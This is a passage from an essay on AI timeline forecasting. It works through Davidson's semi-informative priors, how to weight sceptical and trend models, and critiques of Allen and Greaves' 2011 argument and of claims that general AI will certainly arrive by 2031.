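The hard part is choosing f. A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, for use when nothing else is known, sets it at 1/2. But in 1956 that would have meant a 91% chance of general AI within ten years, which Davidson considered absurd because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. He turned instead to other kinds of discovery, listing 11 great achievements of science and engineering that had taken a median of 75 years. He also cited data suggesting that a notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being settled each year. He called these comparisons fairly weak and chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central guess.

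The table applies his formula to a person who starts in 1956 and has seen 70 failures by 2026.

| Chance in the first year | Wait for a 50% chance, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the first 30 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the next 30 years, as seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 9.1% | 7.5% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 23% | 15% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 38% | 20% |
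| 1/2 | 1 year | 97% | 30% |

Seventy years of failure should greatly lower the expectations of someone who began as an optimist, but they make little difference to someone who began with a first-year chance of 1/300. For the chance of success in the next thirty years to be below 10%, the first-year chance has to be less than about 1/200, so the person must have thought in 1956 that general AI would probably take more than two centuries. People who say "we've been trying for seventy years, so it won't happen in the next thirty" are therefore mostly relying on an assumption that the problem was extremely hard to begin with, which they need to defend separately.

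We can account for Bostrom's point about hardware by starting the count in 2000, when, by Davidson's estimate, computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. That leaves only 26 failures, which raises the thirty-year chance from 20% to 29% for someone who starts with 1/50, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% for someone who starts with 1/300.

Past failures are also weak evidence that general AI is impossible. If someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that general AI was impossible, and otherwise gave it a 1/300 chance of arriving in the first year, the failures up to 2020 should have raised that 20% to only 23%.

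An obvious objection is that general AI was less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 2026, because researchers had to achieve many other things first. Davidson tried versions of his calculation in which general AI requires several separate achievements, while keeping the total chance over the first century the same. This moves some of the probability from the early decades to later ones. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of general AI arriving between 2020 and 2036 was 4.2% if it needed one achievement, 5.4% if it needed two and 6.9% if it needed a hundred. But he assumed that nobody knew how many of the achievements were still missing. Someone who can show that several are missing, and that each will probably take a long time, has a good reason to give a lower figure.

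### What counts as an attempt

AI has far more researchers and more powerful computers than it did in 1957, so a year of research now contains far more effort. Davidson therefore tried counting growth in effort instead of years. In one version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the total time researchers have ever spent on AI. Research in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers has recently grown by about 11% a year. If 4.3% is the ordinary rate, each calendar year of AI research contains as many attempts as about two and a half ordinary years. The past 70 years then count as 174 ordinary years and the next 30 as 74. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this raises the chance of general AI arriving in the next 30 years from 7.5% to 14%.

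In another version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run. Davidson's middle assumption was that doubling total research effort is worth five doublings of computing. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year until 2030, the next four years contain about as many attempts as thirty ordinary years. The chance of general AI in those four years is then about 5%, compared with 1% when each calendar year counts as one attempt. In Davidson's own calculations, the chance by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing.

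Some readers think this makes the method worthless. One comment under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the report, says that nobody can define a "first trial" of general AI or give it a sensible probability. A comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* suggests counting the people who are interested in the question. If their number grows exponentially, a randomly chosen one probably lives shortly before general AI arrives, and the median arrival date is only one doubling away. This gives a very different answer from counting attempts, and there is no obvious reason to prefer attempts.

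This objection is right that the choice of unit can change the answer severalfold. Davidson also said he had chosen the weights on his three versions by intuition. His estimates of the probability of general AI ran from 1% to 18% by 2036 and from 5% to 35% by 2100. That range includes the estimates of some very firm sceptics, so the method doesn't refute them. It is more useful for showing what they have to assume.

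More seriously, the calculation ignores everything researchers have learned about AI except that they haven't yet built general AI. Davidson's central estimate from this starting point was a 20% chance of general AI by 2100. His 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which did use evidence about AI, had a median date of 2043. That evidence made far more difference than the starting point, so anyone who uses the starting point as a forecast needs a reason to think the evidence is nearly worthless.

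### When two models disagree

People who trust a sceptical argument have to allow for the chance that it's wrong. Suppose a forecaster has two models of AI progress. The sceptical one gives a 5% chance of general AI within thirty years, and the other, which extends current trends, gives 90%. The overall chance is the average of the two figures, weighted by how much the forecaster trusts each model.

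| Weight on the trend model | Overall chance within thirty years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 6% | 10% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 48% |

To keep the total under 10%, the forecaster must put less than 6% of the weight on the trend model. Even if the sceptical model gave general AI no chance, the trend model could have no more than 11%. A forecaster can therefore find the sceptical argument much more convincing and still not be justified in calling general AI very unlikely. Being 94% sure that one account of AI progress is better than its main rival is hard to justify, given how often experts have misjudged the field.

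The forecaster should also change the weights as results come in. Suppose the trend model starts with a weight of 10%, and an AI system then does something that had a 50% chance under the trend model and a 10% chance under the sceptical model. Because the result was more likely under the trend model, that model's weight should rise to 36%. This one result raises the overall chance of general AI from 14% to 35%.

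The same rule can favour sceptics. Davidson considered someone in 1956 who gave equal weight to three first-year chances of success: 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020, after 64 years without success, the weights should have shifted to about 7%, 36% and 56%, with most of the weight on the most pessimistic view.

This kind of updating works only if the models made predictions about the event. Many arguments for a long delay don't give any probability for what AI will do next year, so neither surprising progress nor slow progress can count as evidence for or against them. A trend model's correct predictions are also limited evidence, because the test scores it predicts may not lead to general AI.

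### Five questions to ask

These points suggest some questions for anyone who says that general AI is decades away:

- What exactly has to happen for general AI to have arrived?
- How likely is it, and by what date?
- Would the same argument have ruled out something that machines now do?
- Does it allow for methods that nobody has thought of yet?
- What would change the forecaster's mind?

A bad answer to the third question is often the most damaging. If someone argued ten years ago that a machine would need a body before it could discuss everyday life sensibly, and machines without bodies now do so, the argument must contain a mistake. Its conclusion about general AI may still be true, but people who defend that conclusion should give better reasons for it instead of replacing the old example with a harder one and keeping the rest of the argument.

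The last question helps to separate the reasons that shape a forecast from those that don't. In 2016, Muehlhauser complained that almost no forecasters explained their reasoning in enough detail for a critic to identify which number to dispute. He sometimes persuaded people that they were wrong about something, such as what to conclude from AI's past failures, but they rarely changed their overall forecast. He suspected that those reasons had never influenced the forecast much, and that the same might be true of his own reasons.

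His own forecast from that year does fairly well on these questions. He defined the target in terms of occupations, skill, training time and cost, and he gave a 70% chance that it would be reached in 10 to 120 years. He was confident that general AI wouldn't arrive within ten years, partly because machines still lacked abilities such as long-term memory and planning at several levels of detail. Those ten years have passed, and he was right. He also admitted that he relied mostly on intuition to turn a list of missing abilities into a number of years.

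### Paul Allen's argument from 2011

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain research, made a well-known argument for a long delay. In October 2011, he and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*, in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that the singularity would come around 2045.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument step by step. General AI needs the right software as well as faster computers. Researchers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by inventing something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

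Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress gets harder instead of faster. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them as writing that every structure in the brain had been "precisely shaped by millions of years of evolution" for a particular purpose. If so, researchers would have to work out each structure separately.

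Some of the research described in Bostrom's 1998 paper suggests that large parts of the brain learn their jobs. When experimenters connected newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind since early childhood can use the visual part of their brain to read Braille. Someone copying the brain might therefore need to know only a few general learning rules and a rough starting layout. Bostrom accepted that copying the brain would be much harder if each ability turned out to depend on its own complicated inborn structure.

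Allen and Greaves were clearer about their date than about what they were forecasting. They described the singularity as the point at which ever smarter machines surpass all human abilities. This goes well beyond general AI, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029, sixteen years before the singularity. If general AI arrived in 2040 and the singularity in 2060, Allen and Greaves would be right about the singularity, but readers who had taken the article to be about general AI would be badly misled.

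Allen and Greaves didn't give a probability. They said only that the singularity would be "a very long time coming". This matters because their argument covers three separate routes to general AI. If each has a 10% chance of success by 2045 and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 49%. So each route can be unlikely to succeed even if general AI is about as likely as not by 2045. The combined chance would be lower if the same obstacle blocked all three routes, which may be why Allen and Greaves also applied the complexity brake to AI research, though they had much better evidence for it in brain science.

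The argument does worst on the question about what machines can do now. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, the article gave inferring that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance as an example of something AI couldn't do. Today's language models make that inference easily, and their developers didn't first have to understand how people make it. The commenter disagreed with Allen, but thought general AI would probably be close by the time a program could do this. That hasn't clearly come true either, so both seem to have overestimated how much of general intelligence the example required.

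Allen and Greaves wrote that general AI would first require a scientific understanding of human thought. Developers have since built programs that translate, write essays and produce mathematical proofs without that understanding, so it is at least unnecessary for many skills that once seemed to need it. Allen and Greaves could fairly reply that they had ruled out only general AI, not clever programs.

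The article did allow for AI invented from scratch, which in principle includes methods nobody had thought of, but it described this route as unlikely because AI research seemed far from the goal and wasn't improving exponentially. That was a reasonable description of 2011, but neural networks succeeded at image recognition only a year later. The article gave too little weight to the possibility that the pace would change.

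Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, defended copying the brain as a route to AI, arguing that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. Allen and Greaves had partly anticipated this, arguing that even a perfect scan shows only how the parts connect, so the builders still have to know how each part behaves. Their doubts about copying the brain look more justified today than their doubts about building AI from scratch, since nobody is close to emulating a human brain.

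They said that Kurzweil's date would require a massive acceleration in brain science. Such an acceleration might change their minds and is worth watching for, but it concerns only the routes to general AI that depend on understanding the brain. As AI Impacts presents it, their argument includes no result in AI research that would count against it. AI Impacts also complains that the claims about slow progress are too vague to use, because a reader can't tell from "slow" and "far to go" whether researchers will achieve general AI by a particular year.

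General AI may still not exist in 2045. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines that can do every task was 2042, so the researchers as a group gave only slightly better than even odds that such machines would exist by 2045. But a forecaster who predicts a later date would now need to explain why the methods that produced today's systems will stall. Allen and Greaves couldn't have discussed those methods because nobody was using them yet.

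### A claim of certainty within five years

Suppose someone says at the end of 2026 that general AI is certain to arrive by the end of 2031. The claim has a date and a probability, but its definition of general AI matters even more than in a long forecast, because a system that does most office work is much more likely to arrive by then than one that meets the definition of HLMI. Someone who can switch between these definitions as the deadline approaches hasn't made a definite forecast.

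"Certain" is also an extreme probability. Davidson's simplest calculation gives general AI a 1.3% chance of arriving in the next five years if the first-year chance is 1/300, and less than 7% even if it is Laplace's 1/2. Counting growth in computing raises the 1.3% to several per cent. These figures ignore what AI can already do, so they don't show that a five-year forecast is wrong, but they show how much evidence it needs. Moving from 7% to 50% requires evidence about 14 times as likely if general AI arrives by 2031 as if it doesn't. Reaching 95% requires evidence about 270 times as likely.

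Rapid progress on programming tests is good evidence that general AI is closer than people thought, but it doesn't narrow down the date much. We would expect much the same test scores now whether general AI were going to arrive before 2031, in 2036 or in 2040. The strongest evidence for a date before 2031 would be something common in the years just before general AI and rare otherwise, such as AI systems that run a whole research programme without help, which nobody has reported yet.

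Doubt about which model is right limits confidence here too. Suppose a fast model gives a 99% chance by 2031 and a slower one gives 5%. To reach 95% overall, a forecaster must put about 96% of the weight on the fast model. Even forecasters who expect very rapid progress are less confident than that about easier targets. Halstead, for example, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, assuming nobody slows development down.

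We can test an optimistic claim by asking whether the same argument would have wrongly predicted general AI at some earlier date. Someone who argued only that machines had just done something that used to need intelligence, so the rest would follow soon, would have been wrong after the early successes of the 1950s and again after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. An argument based on the measured growth of time horizons is stronger, since that trend has continued for several years. But anyone making it still has to explain why a machine that completes long programming tasks will soon be able to do nearly everything else.

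Someone who predicts an early arrival must allow for obstacles that nobody has thought of, just as a sceptic must allow for unknown methods. The known obstacles are already enough to rule out certainty. Computing power may grow more slowly after about 2030, developers may not find a way for models to keep learning on the job, and governments or companies may decide to pause development.

Finally, people who are certain have no reason to say what would change their minds, because they don't expect anything to. A forecaster could instead give general AI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, and promise to lower that to 20% if the length of the tasks models can complete hasn't at least doubled by the end of 2027. That forecast would still be far more optimistic than most experts' views, but readers could check part of it within about a year.
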